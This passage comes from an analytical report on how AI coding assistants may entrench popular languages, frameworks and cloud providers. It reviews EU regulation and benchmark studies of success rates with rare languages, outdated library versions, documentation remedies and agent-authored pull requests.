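European law does little for customers in that position. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) pointed out that the EU's cloud-switching rules protect customers who want to leave a provider, but not those whose provider stops serving them. Under these rules, part of the Data Act and in force since September 2025, a cloud provider can demand at most two months' notice from a departing customer and must help with the move. From 12 January 2027, providers will also be banned from charging for switching, including for transferring the customer's data out.

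The Data Act should make it cheaper for the gym owner to move bookings and photographs to another cloud. But the page's code may call one provider's login, storage and messaging services by name, and those parts would still need rewriting. For a small program with little data, the rewriting is likely to be most of the cost of moving, and VIBench suggests that agents can add a lot of provider-specific code at once.

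The EU's Digital Markets Act puts further duties on "gatekeepers", large platforms that businesses need to reach customers. In June 2026 the European Commission preliminarily concluded that AWS and Azure should be gatekeepers, although neither meets the Act's numerical thresholds. The Commission cited high switching costs and lock-in, according to TMTPost's *欧盟委员会初步认定AWS及Azure应被列为《数字市场法》守门人，亚马逊、微软面临更严格审查*. It also found that AI tools had become decisive in companies' choice of cloud, and that much of the growth from AI stayed within the two companies' own ecosystems. Dobler (2026), in *EU-Kommission will AWS und Azure im November zu Gatekeepern erklären*, reported in October that the Commission planned to finalise the decision in November. The companies would then have six months to comply. Gatekeeper status would let the Commission enforce rules on unbundling services and making them work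 with rivals' products, according to Telecompaper's *Microsoft, AWS named gatekeepers under EU competition law*.

The inquiry does not cover Google Cloud, the provider with the largest score in VIBench. It is also unclear whether the Act's ban on self-preferencing, in which a company favours its own products over rivals' on a platform it controls, would apply to a coding assistant. The ban concerns ranking, meaning how prominently a service presents its own products and competing ones. An assistant that adds Google's storage service to a user's code does not show the user a ranking. A regulator might argue that picking one provider is the most extreme form of ranking, but no court has yet accepted that argument.

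General competition law can apply even without a ranked list. The Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for placing its own shopping service above rivals' in search results, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. The law does not require proof of intent, so a purely behavioural measure like VIBench could be relevant evidence. But the company must be dominant in some market, and its conduct must be capable of harming competition there. Google was dominant in search, but no maker of coding assistants clearly has that position, since Claude Code, Codex and Grok Build compete for the same developers. The United States has no equivalent of the Digital Markets Act, so a case there would rest mainly on general antitrust law, which also requires market power.

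## Success rates with popular and rare languages and frameworks

An assistant can strengthen an incumbent even when developers make every choice themselves. If it writes working code with a popular framework and broken code with a rare one, they have a good reason to pick the popular one. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (Gu, Li et al., 2025) tested for this difference with programming puzzles and small web applications. The title refers to a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who already have much receive more.

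### Puzzles in nine languages

Gu and colleagues gave five models 3,011 problems from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews. Each model answered each problem once in each language, and LeetCode's automatic judge marked the answers. The October 2025 version of the study covered eight languages. The version accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026 added C, bringing the total to 135,495 answers. The table shows the share of answers from three of the models that passed all the judge's tests.

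| Language | GitHub projects with over 100 stars | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 185,000 | 80% | 68% | 42% |
| JavaScript | 172,000 | 76% | 65% | 46% |
| Java | 125,000 | 79% | 69% | 46% |
| C++ | 85,000 | 79% | 69% | 42% |
| Go | 45,000 | 77% | 50% | 39% |
| Rust | 38,000 | 71% | 52% | 24% |
| Erlang | 1,200 | 24% | 1% | 1% |
| Racket | 450 | 21% | 17% | 2% |

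The gap was wider on harder problems. On the 720 that LeetCode rates as hard, DeepSeek-V3 solved 59% in Python and 54% in Go, but fewer than 5% in Erlang or Racket.

Gu and colleagues originally concluded that the more popular a language is, the more often models succeed with it. DeepSeek-V3's results look more like a threshold. It scores three points lower in Go than in Python, although Go has only a quarter as many well-starred projects. In Erlang, which has about a fortieth as many as Go, it scores more than 50 points lower than in Go. The test included no language between Erlang's 1,200 projects and Rust's 38,000, so it can't show where the drop begins. For weaker models, the drop comes at a higher level of popularity. Qwen3-Turbo, from Alibaba, solved 37% of the problems in Python and 33% in Go, but only 2% in Rust.

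The study's headline comparison, between popular languages and Go, Rust, Erlang and Racket, overstates the gap. For DeepSeek-V3, it reports a difference of 44.8 percentage points (49.6 in the October 2025 version), but averaging the study's own success rates gives about 28 points (30 in the earlier version). Without Erlang and Racket, the difference is only about two points.

These languages differ in more than popularity. DeepSeek-V3 solved 68% of the problems in C, fewer than in Go or Rust, although C is decades older and very widely used. C has no built-in hash tables or lists that grow, which many puzzles call for. Erlang and Racket are functional languages, which build programs mainly from functions and avoid changing stored values, so their style as well as their rarity may hurt the models' results. Most of the problems were online with worked answers before the models' training ended.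 Those answers are mainly in popular languages, so some of the gap may come from the models having memorized them.

Gu and colleagues also argue that models fail differently in rare languages, where most failures are compile errors, meaning that the code breaks the language's rules and never runs. The counts support a weaker claim. Compile errors caused most of the failures in Java, C++ and Go too, for both DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. What differs is how often they happen. About 60% of all DeepSeek-V3's Racket answers and 48% of its Erlang answers failed to compile, compared with 15% in C++. (These figures assume that the study swapped DeepSeek-V3's wrong answers and compile errors, since it lists 162 compile errors and no wrong answers in Python, the reverse of the pattern for every other model.)

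### Applications in six combinations of frameworks

The second experiment used the coding agents Cursor and CodeBuddy, both running Claude Sonnet 4, and GitHub Copilot, running GPT-5. They built 17 small applications, including a ticket-booking site and a gym session tracker, in six combinations of frameworks. The experimenter wrote no code and gave no advice, only pasting each error message back to the agent until the application worked or the attempts ran out. A gym owner building such a tracker would probably work in much the same way.

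The agents finished most applications in Vue with Spring Boot, in React with Express, and in Django, often within one to three attempts. In Svelte with FastAPI and in SolidJS with Actix, many applications took more than five attempts or never worked.

Popularity alone doesn't explain this result either. Svelte and FastAPI each had more GitHub stars than Spring Boot, but they are newer and have had less time to accumulate public code. The prompts also differed. In the published example, the Django prompt let the agent choose the front-end framework, while the other five specified both the front-end and back-end frameworks.

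Gu and colleagues then compared three stacks (combinations of tools) on each of eight more specialised tasks, such as a chat server. Mainstream stacks typically needed one or two rounds of correction, while niche ones often needed five to ten. The grouping is not entirely clear. The results label the mainstream stacks A and the niche ones C, but the published prompt for one task, a gateway that forwards web requests, lists Rust as A and Python as C.

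Gu and colleagues add that the models "disproportionately favored" Python and JavaScript even where other languages suited the task better. These experiments can't show such a preference because each prompt specified the stack, so they measure only whether an agent can work with it.

In *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants*, co-author Liang writes that AI assistance makes popular languages even more popular. The final abstract is more careful, describing a large difference in performance that "suggests a feedback loop" and stating that AI is not the only influence on adoption. The data support the abstract's wording better, since nobody in the study chose a language because of the models' success rates.

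### How much code is enough

Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026), in *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, cover part of the range that Gu and colleagues left out. They gave four models from OpenAI and Alibaba the same 736 short tasks in nine languages, ten times each. Two of the languages, Gleam and MoonBit, were so new that the models had seen almost no code in them. These averages come from their published results for each model.

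| Language | GitHub repositories, July 2025 | All three task sets | Hardest set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,500,000 | 84% | 77% |
| Java | 18,700,000 | 76% | 71% |
| R | 981,000 | 61% | 56% |
| Lua | 517,000 | 71% | 63% |
| Haskell | 155,000 | 58% | 49% |
| Julia | 81,000 | 68% | 55% |
| Racket | 22,200 | 55% | 36% |
| Gleam | 2,900 | 6% | 0.5% |
| MoonBit | 400 | 9% | 0.9% |

Racket has about a thousandth as many repositories as Python, yet the models solved two thirds as many tasks in it. They did far worse in Gleam, which has about an eighth as many repositories as Racket. Among languages with more repositories than Gleam, success rates often don't follow popularity. For example, the models did better in Lua than in R, although R has nearly twice as many repositories. Giagnorio and colleagues suggest that Lua's similarity to Python may help.

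Giagnorio and colleagues trained open models further on a small amount of public Gleam and MoonBit code and documentation (28 million tokens for Gleam and 14 million for MoonBit). Success on the hardest tasks rose from about 1% to about 15%. This method works only on a base model, which has not learned to follow instructions, so they then added the difference in weights between the developer's instruction-following version and its base version. This raised success above 25%. In Liebowitz and Margolis's terms, the disadvantage of a new language is at least partly remediable, but only the company that owns a closed model can retrain it in this way.

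In another test, newer models did better in rare languages, but some of these languages still lagged behind Java. *Perish or Flourish?* (Lang, Lang and colleagues, 2026) tested three generations of OpenAI models on 721 LeetCode tasks in three functional languages and Java. GPT-3.5 solved 9% of the tasks in OCaml and 22% in Java, while GPT-5, with its reasoning turned off, solved 52% and 61%. In Haskell, GPT-5 solved 42%, and nearly a quarter of its answers did not compile. Even working answers often followed the habits of mainstream languages. In Scala, the most common style fault was an explicit `return` statement, which Java requires and experienced Scala programmers avoid.

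In *Why Elixir is the best language for AI*, José Valim (2026), who created Elixir, cites a result that seems to contradict the idea that AI assistants do better with popular languages. Elixir had the highest success rate of 20 languages in a study by the Chinese company Tencent, with Claude Opus 4 solving 80% of the problems. However, a Hacker News commenter pointed to a caveat in Tencent's paper. Tencent used a weaker model to remove problems that were too easy, but that model may have failed easy problems in rarer languages such as Elixir, leaving them in the test.

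### Agents that can run their code

Most of these tests used older models that answered once, without running their code. Two studies of deliberately strange programming languages show how much results change when a strong model can experiment. Brainfuck has eight commands, Whitespace consists only of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and a Shakespeare program reads like a play. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) contains 80 short problems, all of which the best models solved in Python and JavaScript. In the strange languages, no model solved more than about 11%, although each prompt included the language's documentation. Letting models see the output of their code and try up to five times barely helped.

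In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave agents the same problems in four of these languages. The agents could edit files, run code as often as they liked and submit up to three answers per problem to hidden tests. GPT-5.4 solved 99% of the Brainfuck problems, up from at most 6% in the earlier study, and averaged 99.7% across the four languages. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 87%.

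These agents often used a familiar language to generate code in the unfamiliar one instead of writing it directly. In one case, Opus 4.6 wrote a Brainfuck program by hand, which failed. The model then wrote a Python program that generated a Brainfuck program 13 times as long, which passed. When Sharma and colleagues banned such generators, Opus 4.6's Brainfuck score fell from 64 problems out of 80 to 27, and GPT-5.4's fell from 79 to 29. Brainfuck is also small enough to learn completely in one session, unlike most web frameworks.

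Weaker agents did much worse, with Claude Haiku 4.5 averaging 25% and the open model Kimi K2.5 averaging 11%. Written advice about the winning strategy did not help Claude Sonnet 4.6, which solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without it. A small library of working helper code raised its score to 64, but raised Haiku's only from 4 to 7. This suggests that makers of new libraries may help agents more by providing working code than by providing explanations. It also suggests that users of cheaper models will be at a disadvantage with rare tools for longer than users of the best models.

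### The "boring technology" argument

Some developers advise choosing "boring technology", meaning tools whose faults are already well known. Willison thinks AI models pushed people toward such tools a couple of years ago but, after good results with brand-new tools, doubts that they still do. He argues that current models can read a lot of documentation before they start and, in an existing project, can copy the patterns in its code, then run and correct their own work. He says this works "just fine" even with private or very new tools.

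His evidence is his own experience as an expert user, partly with small tools he wrote. Some controlled tests found much less benefit from documentation. In *To See is Not to Master*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on two recent Python libraries that were probably absent from the models' training data, and gave them exact descriptions of the functions each task required. DeepSeek-V3's success rate rose only from 30% to 39% with one library and from 27% to 38% with the other. In a typical failure, another model passed an ordinary array to a function that, according to the description it was given, accepted only a special kind.

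The difference is probably that those models could not run their code. Running it would have produced an error message naming the problem, and an agent could then have fixed the call. *Learning from Execution* (2026) also found many failures even when models had all the documentation they needed, and proposed using the results of earlier runs to write better guidance. Its approach supports Willison's emphasis on testing. A model also has no outdated habits with a tool that is new to it, unlike with a new version of a library it already knows.

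An agent can cost more to use with an unfamiliar language, even when it succeeds. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (Wu, Anderson and Guha, 2026) compared five recent models in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml. Token use, which largely determines the price, varied sharply by language, and the agents repeatedly wrote code that did not compile when working in less familiar languages.

Popularity doesn't fully explain cost either. For *Which programming language is best for AI coding agents?*, Yusuke Endoh, a developer of the Ruby language, had Claude Code build a small version of the file-tracking tool Git in 13 languages. According to daily.dev, only three of 600 runs failed, two in Rust and one in Haskell. Ruby was the cheapest at $0.36 a run, followed by Python at $0.38, while C cost $0.74. Ruby also cost less than TypeScript, which is far more widely used. The programs were only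 about 200 lines long, so the ranking might differ for larger projects.

### Using a tool and suggesting it

Willison was describing what happens after a person has chosen a tool, not which tool an agent would suggest. GPT-4o-mini has been tested on both. In Gu and colleagues' puzzles, it did almost as well in Go (39%) as in Python (42%). But in Twist and colleagues' test, it used Go in only 2% of its answers for a web server, even though it had ranked Go first for the task. Puzzles and web servers need different skills, but a lack of ability in Go is unlikely to explain why it so rarely used the language it ranked first.

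Better models can therefore narrow the difference in success rates without changing which tools they suggest. A developer who names a new framework and uses a strong agent will often get a working program. The gym owner, who doesn't name a framework, gets the default even if the agent could have used another one well.

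## Old and new versions of the same library

An agent that can use a library well may use a new version of it in outdated ways. Maintainers occasionally change a library's interface, the names and arguments other programs use to call it. A breaking change stops existing code from working. Maintainers often deprecate the old form first, which means that it still works but they advise against it and may later remove it.

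The JavaScript library glob, which finds files whose names match a pattern, had a breaking change between versions 8 and 10. Code for version 8 uses `import glob from 'glob'` and calls `glob.sync(path)`. Version 10 requires `import { globSync } from 'glob'` and `globSync(path)`. *Update from Hell* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a Harvard project in which an update bot raised glob's version number from 8.1.0 to 10.3.3. A person then had to rewrite the import and the calls in the program and its tests.

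An assistant that has mostly seen version 8 code will tend to write the old form. In a project that uses version 8, that code works but leaves more to rewrite later. In a new project with the latest release, the program fails as soon as it starts, and an agent that can run it sees an error to fix. Deprecated forms are likely to last longer because they still run, so nothing prompts anyone to replace them.

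An agent may also pick an old version of the library itself. *YUL* (2026) found that agents relying on memory usually declare an outdated version, particularly for GitHub Actions and for Maven, a registry for Java. They seldom do so on npm and PyPI, the JavaScript and Python registries, because they run a command that fetches a suitable release or allow any version above a minimum. An agent using those registries can therefore install a new release and then write code for an old one. Some outdated choices are deliberate. For example, two agents usually chose an old release of the Kotlin language for a project that had to run on Java 7.

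### What models know about 29 versions

Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *LibEvoBench*, tested 13 models on different versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. They searched about 70,000 public dependency files for the versions that projects use, many of them several years old, and kept ten versions each of PyTorch and NumPy and nine of SciPy. They classed a function as stable if its form was identical in every version covered, and as evolving if the maintainers had added, removed or changed it. Depending on the library, 33% to 71% of functions were evolving.

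The benchmark has about 124,000 questions of three types. In the first, the model fills in a missing call in real code from a project that uses a known version of the library. In the second, it names a function from a description with the name blanked out. In the third, it gets a function's name and a version number and has to list the arguments. The models answered without tools and, in the main test, without a reasoning step. The scores below are averages over all three libraries, out of 100.

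| Model | Stable functions | Evolving functions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 | 5.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 | 6.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 | 9.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.8 | 71.6 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3.5, largest | 80.2 | 68.9 | 11.3 |
| Qwen3.5, middle | 70.5 | 62.3 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3.5, smallest | 63.3 | 54.7 | 8.6 |

Scores on stable functions were about the same for old and new releases. Scores on evolving functions were close to those on stable functions at the oldest releases, but fell as the releases became newer. In PyTorch, the gap between the two grew from 7.5 points at the oldest release to 24.8 at the newest for GPT-5.1, and from 5.6 to 11.5 for Sonnet 4.6. Letting the models reason first raised their scores, but the gap still widened at about the same rate.

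The knowledge cutoff explains only part of this. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 all have cutoffs later than every release in the test, yet their gaps still grew toward the newest releases. For models with cutoffs inside the range, scores on evolving functions fell by 4.8 points across releases from before the cutoff and by another 8.3 points after it. Cipollone and colleagues infer that scores depend on how much code using a version had accumulated by the time of training. A change made shortly before the cutoff appears in the training data alongside years of examples of the old form.

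This inference is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The functions that maintainers add to a mature library may also be more specialised than the older ones, and so harder for a model to recall however much code uses them. A direct test would compare a model's score on each function with how often the function's current form appears in public code. If the inference is right, assistants could slow the move to the new form, because each program they write in the old form makes it more common in later training data.

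Larger models did not solve the problem. The three Qwen3.5 models have the same training data but range from 35 billion to 397 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The larger ones scored higher throughout, but their scores on evolving functions fell almost in parallel. Newer models did better, and the average gap more than halved between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4. That improvement could come from later data or from other changes in training. The newest model tested, GPT-5.5, dates from April 2026, before the GPT-6 family.

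The models rarely named a function that belonged only to a different version. Their wrong answers were mostly other real functions from the same library or invented names. Cipollone and colleagues think that models fall back on common functions that work in most versions, so the code often runs and nothing prompts an agent to look anything up. Stating the library's version in the prompt barely helped. In a separate run, Sonnet 4.6 answered 16,444 PyTorch questions that all stated the version, and it never used the web search available to it.

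Older models had the same problem in a cruder form. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which 25% to 38% of the library calls that models wrote were deprecated. Human developers are also slow to change. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) cites a finding that only 22% of deprecated uses are ever replaced.

### Giving the model current documentation

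The obvious remedy is to give the model the current documentation. Cipollone and colleagues report that scores rose by 10 to 20 points when they added a description of the missing call. But that description mainly told the model what the call should do, so the gain is weak evidence that documentation would help with a changed interface.

Ashik and colleagues tested the remedy more directly, using 270 changes to Python libraries made after their 11 models were trained. The models always got a short note about each change, and in one condition they also got the function's full documentation. By the study's counts, the share of all answers that both adopted the change and ran rose from about 34% to 58% with the documentation. Telling the models to reason first and then check their code against the documentation helped further. Functions that kept their name but changed their arguments caused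 the most trouble. The models all had knowledge cutoffs before December 2023 and could not run their code, so current agents should do better.

Tests with agents show larger gains, though the agents have to read the documentation first. In *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals*, Vercel tested several ways of giving agents the documentation for functions new in version 16 of its framework, Next.js. The last row in the table uses AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions that many coding agents read at the start of every session.

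| How the agent got the documentation | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 53% |
| A skill it could open if it chose to | 53% |
| The same skill, with an instruction to use it | 79% |
| An index of the documentation in AGENTS.md | 100% |

The optional skill failed because the agent did not open it in 56% of cases, much as Sonnet 4.6 left its search tool unused. The index took up only 8 kilobytes and listed files that the agent could open. The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because Vercel wrote the documentation, the tests and the framework, and its percentages are consistent with a suite of only 19 tasks. Vercel also chose functions that were missing from the models' training data, which makes the starting score lower than it would be in everyday work.

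In a later run of Next.js' *AI Agent Evaluations*, with 12 agents and 21 tasks, documentation raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 71% to 100% and GPT-5.4's from 86% to 95%, but raised the open model Kimi K2.5's only from 19% to 52%. Newer models do well on Nuxt, a comparable framework built on Vue. In Nuxt's *AI Agent Evaluations*, eight of the 11 models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro, passed at least 97% of the tasks by December 2026. Those results don't show how much the models already knew and how much they looked up.

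Google had the same problem when it replaced its software development kit (SDK), the library programs use to call its Gemini models. Gemini kept writing code for the old one. Schmid and McDonald (2026), in *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills*, gave Gemini models 117 coding requests and counted any answer that used an old SDK as a failure. Without help, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash both succeeded 6.8% of the time. A skill with current model names, short examples and links to the documentation raised the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate from 28.2% to 96.6%, according to The Decoder's *Google's new Gemini API Agent Skill patches the knowledge gap*. The test checked which SDK the code used, so some successful answers may still have contained other errors.

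Too much documentation can make agents less successful. Google's skill once included an instruction for agents to consult the full specification, in files of more than 80,000 tokens each. Removing that instruction raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate to 70% but lowered Gemini 3 Flash's by just under two points.

Up-to-date information can also be wrong for a particular project. In one case from *BeyondSWE* (2026), an agent had to repair a project that used an old version of the Python framework Django. It applied a newer pattern, and the tests failed. An assistant in *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025) failed a task that depended on the installed version of PyTorch, even though it could search the web.

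### Upgrading existing code

Writing new code for a new version is easier than moving a whole project to it. Luo and colleagues collected 203 real upgrades in which a bot changed the version number and a person then had to repair the code. They gave agents each project as it was before the upgrade, access to the libraries' documentation, and an hour to finish the upgrade. The best combination, GPT-5.5 in GitHub's Copilot agent, completed 100 of the 203. The same model completed only 70 in Claude Code, so the software around the model made a large difference. Agents often updated some of the affected files and missed others.

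Luo and colleagues then wrote a skill that told agents to read the migration guides, search the whole project for affected code and test the result. It raised the best combination's score by 15%, or about 15 more upgrades, and Codex's by about 6. The collection is hard by design, since it leaves out every upgrade that needed only a new version number. The agents could read the documentation, but at best they still failed almost half of the upgrades.

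### What maintainers have done

Assistants that keep writing the old interface give maintainers a reason to postpone breaking changes. Google made such changes anyway, as Mark McDonald of Google DeepMind recounts in a talk transcribed in Conffab's *Building SDKs in the Agentic Era*. Google released its first SDK in 2023, but its models began to learn it only with Gemini 1.5 and 2.0, because a model is released six to twelve months after its training data is frozen. Google then deprecated that SDK and published a new one. McDonald expected models to learn the new SDK by about the first half of 2026, but at the end of 2025 Google introduced another way of calling Gemini.

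Gemini 2.5 Flash answered a simple request with code for the old SDK and chose Gemini 1.0, a model that Google had already shut down, so the program failed when users ran it. Google tried several fixes before it settled on skills. An instruction file worked well, but few people found it, and it added almost 6,000 tokens to every request. Google also published a plain-text version of its documentation for agents, with an index called llms.txt, but agents had to work through several long pages. A third option was Context7, an outside server that supplies documentation for popular libraries. McDonald praised it but thought that relying on another company's service complicated Google's own products.

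Google also began to train its models on the new SDK after their main training. This extra training and a later cutoff raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's score above 70% without the skill, and adding the skill raised it to 90%. McDonald acknowledged that this training does little for anyone else. Maintainers of independent libraries cannot add new interfaces to Gemini's training this way.

Vercel has built instructions for agents into Next.js. Since version 16.2, released in March 2026, the package has included documentation matching its version, and new projects direct agents to it (Next.js team, 2026). In version 16.3, the development server adds a notice to AGENTS.md when it detects an agent. The notice is headed "This is NOT the Next.js you know" and tells the agent to read the relevant guide before writing any code. If a user deletes the notice, the server restores it unless the user has changed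 a setting. The Next.js team also withdrew its earlier skills and server tools for looking up documentation because the bundled copy had replaced them.

Maintainers have begun to automate the upgrade as well. The command `next upgrade --agent`, described in the Next.js guide for coding agents, collects the migration guides for the versions involved and passes them to a coding agent. The *Migration skill* for tldraw, a toolkit for building drawing applications, has an agent read the release notes between the old and new versions, upgrade the packages, fix the resulting errors and replace deprecated calls. tldraw's makers call the skill experimental and advise users to review every change.

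These companies all went ahead with their changes and wrote instructions for agents. That is weak evidence about maintainers in general, because maintainers who leave an old interface alone rarely announce it, and all three companies have paid staff to write and test such material. The instructions also need maintenance. Schmid and McDonald warn that users must update skills by hand, so an old copy can leave agents using an outdated interface. Bundled documentation avoids this problem because it changes with the library, but agents find it only in projects that already use that library. It can therefore help Next.js 16 replace Next.js 15, but not help a new rival replace Next.js.

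## Agents and libraries in real projects

Most of the tests so far gave a model a short task written by a researcher. In everyday work, an agent is more often asked to change a project that already has its libraries. GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, counted 110 million pull requests started by agents in September 2026. (A pull request is a proposed set of changes that a project's maintainers can merge or reject.) These made up more than 40% of that month's pull requests, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). GitHub counts only the agents it can detect and calls the figure a minimum, as Rojas (2026) explains in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*.

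### Imports and new dependencies

*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2026) examined how coding agents use libraries in real projects. Twist and Zhang had both worked on the earlier test of eight models' Python libraries. The new study covered 26,760 pull requests from a collection dated November 2025. Five agents (Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot) wrote them for 1,832 repositories with more than 100 stars each.

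A program searched the lines the agents had added for imports and manifest entries. An import makes a library available in one file of code, and a manifest, such as Python's `requirements.txt`, lists the outside libraries the whole project needs. An agent that uses a library the project already has adds only an import, while one that brings in a new library should also add it to the manifest.

| Language | Repositories | Pull requests | Import any library | Distinct outside libraries imported | Add a new dependency | Added dependencies with a version |
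|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypeScript and JavaScript | 840 | 7,480 | 40.0% | 2,495 | 0.1% | 100% |
| Python | 530 | 7,190 | 37.8% | 948 | 2.8% | 82.5% |
| Go | 242 | 10,107 | 12.6% | 314 | 0.2% | 100% |
| C# | 220 | 1,983 | 45.5% | 231 | 6.1% | 46.9% |
| All | 1,832 | 26,760 | 29.5% | 3,988 | 1.3% | 75.0% |

Go lowers the overall percentages. It accounted for 13% of the repositories but 38% of the pull requests, and Go programmers rely heavily on the language's standard library. Without Go, 40% of the pull requests import a library and 2% add a dependency.

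Another reason the 1.3% figure is probably too low is that the program seems to have missed single lines added to old manifests. It found only nine TypeScript and JavaScript pull requests that added a dependency, but those nine added 95, and the 16 in Go added 203. Averages above ten suggest that it mostly detected newly created manifests. In a JavaScript manifest, a line naming a library looks much like any other entry unless the program also checks the heading above it. Python and C# lines are easier to recognise, and the combined rate for those two languages is about 3.5%. Even at that rate, agents rarely add dependencies. Twist and Zhang suggest that agents may avoid new libraries because they often struggle to install them.

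The version figures partly reflect each language's tooling rather than the agents' choices. JavaScript's usual installation command writes a version into the manifest automatically, and a Go manifest is invalid without one, so 100% is weak evidence of the agents' habits. The low figure for C# may be an underestimate, because some C# projects keep their version numbers in a separate central file that the program did not read. The agents had a free choice only in Python, where they gave a version 82.5% of the time. Twist and Zhang compare the overall 75% with an earlier study in which about 9% of library-related exchanges with ChatGPT mentioned a version, though they acknowledge that the two are not directly comparable.

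### Variety or inheritance

Twist and Zhang stress that the agents used a wide range of libraries, importing 3,988 distinct outside libraries, whereas each model in the earlier test used fewer than 40. They infer that a real project's context and an agent's greater freedom encourage broader choices.

A simpler explanation for the same numbers is that agents used whatever each project had already installed. If the count of new dependencies is roughly right, at least 94% of the pull requests that imported an outside library declared no new one. The total number of distinct libraries is only about two per repository, so ordinary differences between the 1,832 projects could produce all of the variety. Zhu and colleagues' trials also support this explanation, since agents in them nearly always followed existing code.

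FastAPI was among the ten outside libraries that agents imported most often in Python, but Flask was not, although the models in the laboratory test had strongly preferred it. Crewai, a framework for building AI agents, came third, ahead of Requests and NumPy. It probably ranked so high because agents made many changes in a few repositories that use it, perhaps including its makers' own. Files in a Python project can import one another by the project's full name, and a program that reads only the changed lines can mistake these imports for outside libraries. Twist and Zhang dropped Rust from the study because of a similar problem.

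New dependencies are better evidence of what agents choose. The 2,128 additions included 1,119 distinct libraries, and the ten that agents added most often in Python made up only about 14% of Python additions. But much of this variety came from a few pull requests that created whole new projects. A new project needs libraries for many jobs, so an agent that always picked the same library for each job would still add many different ones. To show that an agent has no favourites, a study would have to hold the job fixed and see whether the agent's choice changes.

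Twist and Zhang's lists allow one rough comparison of this kind, between Requests and the newer httpx, which both fetch data over the web. Agents imported Requests in 125 pull requests and httpx in 53, a 70/30 split. They added Requests as a new dependency in 24 pull requests and httpx in at most 12. Requests therefore accounted for at least two thirds of these additions, which is close to its share of imports, but its share could be much larger. The counts are too small to show whether agents reflect Requests' lead or amplify it.

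The study also did not count how often people added dependencies to the same repositories, or how often the person directing the agent had named the library. Maintainers had merged 57% of the pull requests that added a dependency, compared with 73% of all the pull requests, so some of the agents' choices never entered the projects.

If agents mainly inherit a project's libraries, they preserve the choices that people made earlier. That doesn't bring an established library any new projects, but it gives later models more examples of that library. Every pull request that adds a React page to a project begun in 2018 adds React code to the public record, even though nobody has chosen React again.

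### The projects that the study leaves out

The study's full collection covers more than 116,000 repositories, but it has detailed records of changes only for the 2,807 most popular, about 2% of them, selected with a cutoff of 100 stars. A repository usually needs time to collect that many stars, and by then someone has chosen its framework, database and hosting. The remaining repositories presumably include most of the small and new projects, which matter most to young libraries.

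Agents are also very active in new projects. Among repositories created in the year to September 2026, those with a configuration file for an agent averaged eight times as many commits (saved sets of changes) as those without one, according to Rojas. GitHub calls this a correlation, since people who set up an agent may be working on busier projects. A study of established repositories therefore can't show whether agents start new projects with the same few tools. Laboratory tests do suggest that agents strongly favour certain tools, but they don't measure how often users overrule those choices.

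### Developers who use more AI

*Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) follows individual developers instead of agents to see how their work changed as they used more AI. It analyses about 31 million commits to open-source Python projects from 2019 to 2024, made by 100,097 developers in the United States and about 60,000 in China, France, Germany, India and Russia.

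The researchers first trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into groups, to distinguish AI-written Python functions (self-contained blocks of code) from human-written ones. The human examples came mostly from 2018, before capable code generators existed. For the AI examples, one language model described each human function in English and a different model wrote a function from that description. Given one function of each kind, the classifier rates the AI function as more likely to be AI-written about 96% of the time.

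A classifier still makes mistakes, so the share of functions it flags is not the true share. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), the first version of the study, gives the correction:

AI share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose the classifier correctly flags 90% of AI-written functions and wrongly flags 10% of human-written ones. If it flags 33% of a developer's functions, the estimated AI share is (0.33 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or about 29%. The actual estimate for American developers at the end of 2024 was also about 29%.

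The second step compared each American developer with the same person in other quarters:

log(N + 1) = β × AI share + developer effect + quarter effect + error

N is a count for one developer in one quarter, such as commits or newly tried libraries. The developer effect controls for lasting differences between people, such as a habit of trying new libraries. The quarter effect controls for changes that affected everyone at once. The remaining comparison is whether a developer's count rose in the quarters when their AI share rose.

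An increase from no AI use to the average share of 29% was associated with 3.6% more commits and 2.7% more new combinations of libraries. These effects are small. A developer who would otherwise try 20 new combinations in a quarter would try about half a combination more. Daniotti and colleagues think the true effects are larger, because errors in measuring each person's AI use lower the estimates.

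The 2025 version separates what was new to the developer from what was new to everyone in the data. Its estimates differ slightly from the published ones, so the pattern matters more than the exact sizes.

| What the developer used for the first time | β (standard error) | Change at a 30% AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Library new to the developer | 0.070 (0.027) | +2.1% |
| Combination new to the developer | 0.108 (0.032) | +3.3% |
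| Combination new to everyone in the data | 0.098 (0.029) | +3.0% |
| Library new to everyone in the data | 0.018 (0.014) | +0.5%, not significant |

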